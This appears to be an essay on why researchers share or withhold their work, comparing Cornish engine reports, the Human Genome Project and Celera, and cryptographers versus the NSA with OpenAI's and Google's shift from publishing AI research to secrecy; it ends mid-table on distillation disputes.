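Competition doesn't always make researchers secretive. Cornish engineers competed for work, yet the performance of their engines was published every month for over ninety years. Laboratories in the Human Genome Project kept releasing their data after a company set out to beat them. Academic cryptographers kept publishing when an American intelligence agency wanted more control over their papers. Of these groups, only the genome laboratories were racing a rival toward a single goal, so they are the closest comparison to an AI lab near a breakthrough.

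### Steam engines and blast furnaces

Cornwall's copper and tin mines flooded easily, and the steam engines that pumped them out burned expensive coal shipped from Wales. James Watt patented a much more fuel-efficient engine in 1769. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of what their engine saved on fuel. They also refused to license the patent to local engineers who wanted to make their own improvements. Some mines installed pirate engines, but Boulton and Watt won the resulting court case in 1799. The patent expired a year later, and Cornish mines stopped ordering from them.

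Sharing began only about a decade after the patent ended. Until then, mine owners enjoyed their lower costs and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design, operation and performance of each engine. They wanted the best methods to spread quickly and their engineers to compete.

The reports compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. Watt's pumping engines had reached 26 million. According to an 1844 engineering treatise, the average duty in Cornwall had risen since 1821 from 28 million to over 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million.

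Nuvolari credits the reports with speeding up progress. Some of the improvement may have come anyway, because Richard Trevithick introduced a high-pressure engine with a lot of room for refinement at about the time the reports began. But Trevithick didn't patent the engine, so others could copy and improve it. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, although Cornwall had what Nuvolari considers the most vital engineering community of the time.

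Sharing made sense for several reasons. With no reliable theory of engine design, engineers learned mostly by trial and error, and the reports let them learn from each other's trials. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they cared about costs across the whole district. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, so a high published duty advertised an engineer's skill. The mines sold ore, not engines, so a neighbour's better pump probably took little business away from them.

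The economist Robert Allen had already found similar behaviour among ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north of England, between 1850 and 1875. In 1983 he named it "collective invention". The firms spent little on research but freely told competitors how their blast furnaces were built and how well they worked. *Collective invention* (2004), a set of reading notes on Allen's paper, says that the information travelled through informal contacts and through engineering societies and their publications. Over the period, firms built taller furnaces and used hotter air, which saved fuel and raised the value of the local iron mines.

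Bessen and Nuvolari argue that sharing among rival innovators has not been exceptional since the nineteenth century. But both districts progressed through many small improvements, none of which brought its finder a large prize. In the earlier model of two labs, a lab loses almost nothing by publishing under those conditions. The one large advance in the Cornish case was Watt's, which led to three decades of monopoly, and collective invention began only after that monopoly ended.

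### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to work out the full sequence of human DNA. At the time, human genetics teams raced to find the genes behind diseases and often kept data and materials from competitors, even after publication. Several companies were seeking patents on fragments of genes whose function they didn't know. American rules from 1992 gave the project's scientists six months to release their data.

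In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from the transcript, participants' notes and interviews. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had been sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm, proposed that the large laboratories post every stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 letters online, preferably each day. Finished sequence would go to public databases immediately. Worm researchers had found that early sharing helped them catch errors and avoid duplicating work.

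Many of the others worried about quality. One participant said people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see when something had gone wrong. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open data but thought scientists needed more than a day to check whether a machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a private nonprofit institute, later objected in the journal Science to imposing the same rule on every laboratory. According to the official record, the participants endorsed the Bermuda Principles unanimously, but Olson doubted that even a majority had supported them.

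The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, could still insist on rapid release because together they paid for 90% of the Human Genome Project's human sequencing. In 1996 both made it a condition of their grants. American law prevented NIH from forbidding its grantees to seek patents, but the agency warned that it would watch for attempts to patent raw sequence. One reason for requiring rapid release was that publication made such patents harder to get. When China joined the project in 1999, Chinese funders had to accept daily release as well.

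The laboratories could also see whether others were complying. They posted their sequence on public websites, and at each annual meeting they compared what every centre had promised with what it had delivered. Elbert Branscomb, who directed an American government genome institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation". From 1997, a centre could reserve new regions only up to about three times the amount it had released the year before, so a centre that held back its data would lose its claim to future work.

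Compliance was still uneven. In 1997 some centres released data only once a quarter because of technical problems. Early release also created a dispute over credit, because other scientists could analyse the data before its producers published their own analysis. Between 1998 and 2003 the project repeatedly revised its rules on how outsiders could use the data while being fair to its producers.

Some companies also wanted the data to be public. In 1994 the drug company Merck announced it would fund a public collection of gene fragments, because broad patents held by other firms could have obstructed its research. Waterston's laboratory sequenced the fragments and placed them in a public database within 48 hours. By August 1995 it had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck expected to earn money from drugs and wanted the information behind them to be free, much as a chip company gives away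 an AI model because it expects to earn money from chips.

### How the public project responded to Celera

In May 1998 Venter's new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project had been aiming for 2005. The public project's release rule now helped a direct competitor, because Celera could download the public data as they appeared, while the public laboratories had to wait until 2001 for most of Celera's data.

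The public project kept the rule but brought its deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft before then, so that most of the genome would be public as soon as possible. Like the structural biologists who raced to publish protein structures, it accepted lower quality for speed, though in this case the same project later finished the work.

The public laboratories would have gained very little by withholding their data. They had no sequence to sell, and their funders were paying them to publish. Each gene they published first also reduced the value of what Celera was trying to own, because the company could not charge for exclusive access to a gene that was already in a public database. The model of two labs does not include this effect.

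In June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House, although neither had a complete genome. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's draft had depended heavily on their data. Celera's scientists disputed this. The drafts appeared in separate journals in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and declared its work complete in April 2003.

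For the intervening two years, Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced. Williams (2010) describes the terms in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise them, and academics could use them in non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities and nonprofit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003 because, as Venter put it, they "didn't want to wait for it".

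### What Celera's restrictions cost

Williams examined whether these restrictions had discouraged later research. Of the 27,882 genes in her data, Celera had controlled 1,682 for up to two years. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of those genes affected health or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

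That comparison could be misleading because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, so the genes left to Celera may have been less interesting. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time and found that scientists published more about them once they became public.

In a third test, she compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with 635 that it sequenced in 2003. The number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict which group it was in, so the extra year under Celera's control was close to random. The number of papers published each year soon became similar for the two groups. But scientists still knew less about the effects of the genes released later, and this gap lasted until the end of the data. The results were consistent with the permanent loss of a year's research.

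Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. This estimate covers only the restrictions, and she does not conclude that Celera did more harm than good, because its entry may have led to the genome being sequenced sooner. The restrictions were fairly mild, since anyone could read the sequence, whereas outsiders usually can't see an AI company's training recipe at all.

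### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the science of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. They had no access to secret material, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's, regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

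In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' society that had published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing such work might break arms export laws. Meyer did not mention his employer, and the NSA's director later said that Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman and two students were due to present new results at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer thought this was legal and said the university would defend them, but added that "we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also advised against the students speaking, because a professor would be easier to defend. Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

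The government had clearer powers over patents. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. After public protests, it withdrew the order that June. In May, the Justice Department had advised in a non-binding memorandum that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately (cited in Pierce 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also tried to get a new law drafted, but the proposal had no political support.

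Inman turned to persuasion, and at his request a national association of universities set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. Nobody had to take part or follow the agency's advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

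Accounts differ on how far researchers complied. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and that all parties were satisfied with the outcome. Pierce considered the scheme a failure, quoting a description of it as "all but officially ignored". That seems too harsh, given that the whole field was publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, though a few cooperative institutions may have supplied many of the 46. MIT, for example, routinely sent its cryptography research to the NSA and to other experts at the same time.

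In 1989, many cryptographers were still submitting papers to the NSA for review, but others refused (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). The NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received. The paper in Markoff's title was by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from the 1977 conference, who by then worked at Xerox. Xerox said the NSA had asked that the paper not be published, but the agency said it had no record of reviewing it. One of Merkle's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Inman recalled that the review scheme eventually "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

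### Why cryptography stayed open

The NSA had no general legal power to stop people publishing their own ideas, and it did not control all of their funding. In 1980 it objected to research proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science, and suggested they discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman feared the agency would classify the work. The NSF funded both men, though it wanted the right to review potentially sensitive results for up to 60 days before publication. MIT, where Rivest worked, negotiated different wording.

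Cryptographers also had less reason than the fission physicists of 1940 to accept secrecy. The physicists could judge the danger themselves, but the NSA asked cryptographers to trust a judgement it would not fully explain. Hellman had tried to avoid sensitive topics, but the agency's staff would not tell him which ones they were. Members of the study group, who had no security clearance, felt unable to assess how much secrecy was needed.

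There was also a strong public argument for openness. Banks and other businesses were moving to computers and needed to protect their information, and the NSA had not been preparing to do this for them. In 1982, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996).

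Publishing also brought researchers recognition. Hellman later regretted having followed his ego during the dispute instead of working out what was right. The voluntary scheme did little to change this incentive, because authors could submit to a journal and the NSA at the same time. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published before anyone could stop it. Such a paper would also bring its author the most credit, so the scheme was probably least effective for the papers that most worried the NSA.

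The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the keys in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys, which makes the code easier to break by trying them all. Researchers could publish stronger methods, but companies were reluctant to use anything outside the official standards. Inman said strong encryption spread more slowly than he had expected and did less damage to intelligence work than he had feared.

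### Which of these conditions do AI companies meet?

These cases suggest four conditions that help sustain openness. Each group met some conditions better than others, and three cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

| Condition | Cornish engines | Human genome | Cryptography | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders can enforce openness | Partly, since mine managers hired the engineers and ran the reports | Yes, through grants | No, but the NSF funded open work | No |
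| Early release earns dated credit | Yes, each month | Partly, with disputes over later papers | Yes, through publication | Yes for papers, but companies can also get credit without giving the method |
| The gains don't all go to one winner | Yes | Yes for the public laboratories, which had nothing to sell | Mostly | For ordinary improvements, but perhaps not for a breakthrough |
| Others can see who complies | Yes | Yes | Only for published papers | Yes for weights, but mostly no for recipes |

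Investors and customers pay for the leading AI companies' work, and investors usually benefit when a company keeps a good method to itself. No funder has the position NIH and the Wellcome Trust had in 1996. A government could try to require disclosure by law or through its contracts, but a company bound by the rule would lose part of its lead to foreign competitors that weren't. The genome laboratories didn't depend on sales, so they could tolerate a competitor that kept its data private.

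AI researchers can still get credit for a result, and a record of its date, by posting a paper if their employer allows it. But the company can often get most of the credit just by announcing what a model has done. By contrast, a Cornish engineer's reputation came from a report that also described the engine, and a genome centre got credit for the sequence itself.

It would also be hard to check whether a company was following a rule to publish its recipes. In 1996 everyone knew that about 99% of the human genome remained to be sequenced, and each centre later declared which regions it would sequence, so outsiders could notice what was missing. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar list of the methods it has discovered, so they might not notice if a detailed paper left out the setting that mattered most.

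How the gains are divided varies more from company to company. Nvidia and Amazon somewhat resemble the Cornish mine owners, because they can profit from better models even if others have them too. Ai2, with its fully open models, is closer to the public genome laboratories. But Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on selling access to their models. Google has other large sources of income and still keeps its best weights private, so a company doesn't necessarily share just because it can afford to.

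## How did AI labs move from publishing to withholding?

Google's caution is fairly recent. During the 2010s, technology companies recruited academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor, and their papers informed university research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the top AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. OpenAI's change started earlier and is the best documented, because its dispute with Elon Musk has made many of its founders' private emails public.

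### OpenAI's founding promise

Sam Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and promised to share any patents with the world. It argued that a company that didn't need to earn a financial return could concentrate on benefiting people. Donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

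The promise was fairly loose, since it encouraged researchers to publish but did not require them to. The founders had also discussed an exception that the public announcement did not mention. On 20 November, Altman wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email nine years later in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

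### The emails of 2 January 2016

Three weeks after the announcement, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk about the interviews in which OpenAI's leaders praised open-source AI. Hassabis argued that openness was no "panacea" for safety and might make AI more dangerous. He referred Musk to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that publishes corporate emails from public records, reproduces the exchange.

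Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave Musk his view of the essay the same day. He began by summarising its argument that if OpenAI published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could easily build an unsafe AI. The argument assumes that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and that there is a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes enormously more capable in a very short time.

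The argument needs both assumptions, because other people have time to respond to a dangerous system if progress is gradual, and a careless builder gains nothing by neglecting safety if it takes no extra work. Sutskever didn't defend either assumption in the email, but he accepted the practical conclusion that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". On his reading, the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

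This resembles the earlier model of two labs, in which a lab publishes while the goal is distant and stops when it gets close, but the motives differ. In the model, a lab publishes to earn scientific credit and stops because it fears losing the race. Sutskever saw publishing as a way to recruit employees, and his stated reason for stopping was that someone might misuse the science.

In practice the two fears were hard to separate. A company that keeps a method from unscrupulous people by not publishing it also keeps it from competitors, and few organisations had enough hardware to fit Sutskever's description. In July 2017 he estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most used for training AI), while OpenAI had 600. OpenAI's founders also worried about what a rival would do if it won. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned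 that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", referring to Hassabis. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) For someone with that concern, keeping a method from Google served both safety and competition.

### Why recruitment mattered, and why money came to matter more

In February 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people", he wrote, and large computer clusters mattered less. If ideas were scarce, it made sense to give up some secrecy to attract people who could produce them.

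By the following summer Sutskever was putting much more weight on hardware. In June 2017 he explained to Musk that a large cluster had once let a company run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment. He estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. In July he wrote that, given enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He wanted to increase OpenAI's GPUs from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought that AGI might take less than $10 billion in hardware. The same email also proposed increasing the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

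OpenAI (2024) says in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, but its leaders had come to think they needed billions of dollars a year. Donations could not cover that, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary. The Fletcher School reports that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and over $13 billion by 2024, in exchange for a share of future profits capped at 100 times its investment. OpenAI now had financial obligations, though its founding announcement had linked openness to being free of them.

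### The Charter

In 2018, OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it wrote in the charter it released that year that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

The Charter thus made public the plan that Sutskever had described privately two years earlier. It gave safety and security as the only reasons for publishing less. Elsewhere, it expressed concern that a late race to AGI would leave too little time for safety, and promised to help a careful rival that got close first. It also said OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources". But it did not connect competition or the need for resources with publication, and it did not say that openness had been useful for hiring.

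### GPT-2

OpenAI first applied the Charter's sentence to a model when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code because people might use them to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It published a technical paper and a smaller version of the model, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

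Outsiders still learned a lot about how OpenAI had made GPT-2. The company disclosed that the model had 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had chosen pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a measure of users' approval. OpenAI acknowledged that a well-equipped group could use this information to build something similar, and said it aimed to limit who could do so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

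The EFF, an American digital rights group, thought OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better, and objected that the company hinted at dangers without giving evidence. Other developers followed OpenAI's example for a while. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of their similar model, GROVER.

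In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It would publish gradually larger versions and study the effects of each, while sharing the biggest ones privately with partners who worked on AI and security. When OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August, it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It published the full model's weights in November.

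The partners' findings gave some support to both sides. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But in a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is only weak evidence that the original caution was unnecessary, because the public had been using only the smaller versions until then.

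Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each one. The document lists five principles for OpenAI's work and doesn't mention publishing research. Altman writes instead about putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". This is close to what Sutskever meant by "Open" in his 2016 email, that people would get the benefits of AI without the science behind it.

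OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the best evidence that it withheld something for safety reasons. The company had no GPT-2 product to protect, described the method publicly, and released the weights once it was less worried. A purely commercial developer would have had more reason to guard the method.

### GPT-4

OpenAI shared less with each of the next two generations. In 2020 it published GPT-3's size and the main sources of its training data, but sold access to the model through an API instead of releasing the weights. For GPT-4, in March 2023, it withheld almost everything about how it had made the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons for omitting the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method.

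| | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-2, November 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Described in some detail | Described, with a sample released | Described only as public and licensed data |
| Weights | Small version only | Published | Withheld |
| Reason for withholding | Misuse | | Competition and safety |

The GPT-4 report was 98 pages long and mostly disclosed how well the model performed. For example, GPT-4 scored in roughly the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also released Evals, its software for testing models.

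One section shows how a company can announce a technical advance while giving away little of it. OpenAI had found a way to predict how well GPT-4 would learn before finishing the expensive training run. It fitted a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, C is the computing power used to train it, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. The constant c is the part of the loss that extra computing power cannot remove. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But OpenAI plotted computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the graph does not show how much GPT-4 used. Competitors learned that such predictions were possible at this scale, which might have encouraged them to invest in the same approach, but they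 still had to work out for themselves how to train the models.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a data company, tweeted that OpenAI had disclosed "nothing" about the contents of its training set. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told Fortune in 2023 that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment". In an interview with The Verge, quoted by downes.ca, he called both the competitive and the safety reasons "self evident". Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." In the rest of his answer, reproduced in timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*, he said that open-sourcing makes no sense for anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful.

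Sutskever had expected since January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, but in 2023 OpenAI publicly gave competition as a reason for the first time. In the GPT-4 technical report, it said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. OpenAI later began withholding model output as well, when it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users.

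### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning the mission he had helped to fund. OpenAI responded that March by publishing several of the founders' emails, including Sutskever's, to show that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the main text of its post, OpenAI cut off its quotation of Sutskever's email just before the words about recruitment, which made the email look like a straightforward statement of principle. The full sentence suggests that OpenAI's openness was partly a hiring strategy that its leaders expected to end.

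The email weakens any claim that OpenAI deceived Musk about openness, since he agreed with it in writing. It is less relevant to whether the company misled the researchers it hired or the public, who saw only the December 2015 promise and, later, the Charter's warning.

The verdict in May 2026 went against Musk because he had sued too late, so it did not settle whether OpenAI's founders had made commitments that the company later broke, or whether a promise to share research could bind a company at all. The case did produce much of the evidence about how OpenAI's leaders thought about openness.

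### Google

Google's researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, in 2017. OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors, used the design in GPT-2 and GPT-4 and built its most important products on it.

In China Science Daily's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta calls Google's transformer paper a classic cautionary tale. Google patented some aspects of the technology, but Abdalla says nobody pays Google for it. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says in the same article that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains very little from disclosure. One likely reason is that a company that copies a drug has to sell it openly, but an AI company can use a patented training method on its own computers, where the patent holder can't see it.

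The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google had tightened its rules on publishing AI research that February, about three months after ChatGPT's release. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He said Google would from then on share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, by then merged with Google's Brain team, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to former researchers, the lab was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and findings that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research and that its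 new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the rules saved researchers from working on papers that would never get approval.

Both accounts can be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would most help a competitor. The embargo also disadvantages researchers more than the one American physicists accepted in 1940, which protected their claim to have made a discovery first. A DeepMind researcher who waits six months has no such protection if another laboratory publishes the same idea in the meantime.

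### What the counts show

John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, tried to measure how much AI companies contribute to the scientific literature. In 2015 he had drawn attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing company later found to have committed fraud, and he wondered whether AI companies also published little of it. For *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, posted on the preprint site bioRxiv in July 2026, he and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value above $1 billion between 1998 and 2025.

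According to China Science Daily, the team counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author was from one of the companies, which they took as a sign of a substantial contribution. They found 2,077 papers, 1,389 peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had no qualifying papers. The companies' papers made up about 0.1% of all AI papers published in 2025.

The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the team's conditions. Ioannidis argues that without a scientific record, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's claims are true and reproducible.

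Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face objects that the study did not track blog posts, technical reports, or the code and data released with them. Startups often announce models this way because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

This is a good objection to treating papers as a measure of openness. DeepSeek's published weights may be more useful to other developers than dozens of conference papers. But the objection doesn't show that every company is open, because many technical reports leave out what a competitor would most want to know, as GPT-4's did. The sample is also not well suited to studying a change in behaviour. It leaves out Google, Meta and other publicly traded companies, and it probably includes many businesses that sell AI products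 without doing much research, when a company that never published can't have moved from publishing to withholding.

Academic AI research, meanwhile, has become more open. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked a sample of 160 by hand. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open datasets rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

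Conference rules explain only part of this. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the five, was the first to introduce a checklist asking authors how others could reproduce their work. The share of papers with open code was already rising by about 4 percentage points a year, and rose by nearly 6 a year afterwards. Coakley and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a wider movement towards open science. The checklists may have had more effect on the share of papers describing their hardware, which had barely increased before 2019 and then rose by almost 8 points a year.

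The team also estimated that the share of results other researchers could reproduce had grown from 28% to 64%. That estimate is much less certain because it rests on an earlier experiment in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of fifteen that shared only data. Sharing code also doesn't guarantee that it works. Another group tried to run the code from 601 computer science papers and succeeded with fewer than half.

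The conference figures are compatible with growing secrecy at the leading companies, because a study of published papers can't include the ones that companies chose not to submit. A company that withholds its most valuable methods and publishes the rest with full code will look more open in such a study while sharing less of what matters. The study's "open datasets" are also usually public collections that researchers used for an experiment, and they don't show what private text a company used to train its best model. The fall in Wan and colleagues' transparency index is still the most direct evidence of a decline in openness, though changes in measurement may explain part of it.

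### Competition, safety, cost or products?

Safety is the earliest reason for withholding research that appears in OpenAI's documents. Altman proposed restricting dangerous releases in November 2015, and Sutskever planned for less openness in January 2016. Those messages are hard to explain as excuses for commercial secrecy, because they were private and OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time. But safety doesn't explain the timing of the later changes very well. Altman now thinks OpenAI worried too much about GPT-2, yet the company disclosed far less about GPT-4. Google changed its rules within months of a competitor's success, and Dean's explanation was about that competitor.

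Competition therefore seems to be the main reason for the change since 2022. Sutskever said so about GPT-4, and Dean reportedly said so about Google. Safety probably still matters to some of the people making these decisions, but it also gives companies a more respectable reason to do what suits their business. Researchers don't agree on whether open or secret research is safer. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, told China Science Daily that either could speed up the development of models that cause serious problems.

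Rising costs made competition matter more. A nonprofit with donors could give its findings away, but a company that needs billions of dollars has to persuade investors that it will have something to sell. When training is expensive, a university laboratory may not be able to afford to use a published recipe, and the few companies that can are direct competitors. But cost can't have prompted OpenAI's plan, because Sutskever wrote his email about a year before the founders realised how much money they would need. Cost also doesn't explain why Google, which was already very rich, published freely in 2017 and restricted its papers in 2023.

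The move towards products probably also reduced the number of papers. Engineers preparing a release have less time to write, and peer review is slow compared with how quickly companies replace their models. This could explain much of what Ioannidis found, but not the omissions in the GPT-4 report, where OpenAI could have stated the model's size in a single line.

Google's case also suggests that falling behind does not always lead a company to share more. In February 2023, when many people thought Google had fallen behind OpenAI, it became more secretive. Meta similarly withheld Muse Spark before it had caught up. Google may have been behind in products but still ahead in some areas of research, in which case its papers were helping OpenAI. It also had more to lose from a competitor's progress than a little-known follower would, because a better chatbot might threaten its profitable search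 business.

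## How long does a lab's secret last?

When AI companies stopped publishing their best methods, rivals lost only the easiest way to learn them. They can still use a model once it goes on sale, train their own models on its answers, hire the people who made it, steal files, or work out the method themselves.

### Using the released model

Published weights let other companies build on a model without knowing how its developer trained it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Cursor, which makes coding software, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

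A proprietary model reveals less than an open one, but its release still shows rivals that an ability is achievable. Rivals can also use the model in their own research. In its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude to help develop training environments and study new model designs.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, passes on some of the stronger model's abilities but not its weights or training recipe. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

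In that February announcement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September report gave much larger numbers.

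| Company | Exchanges in the February announcement | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
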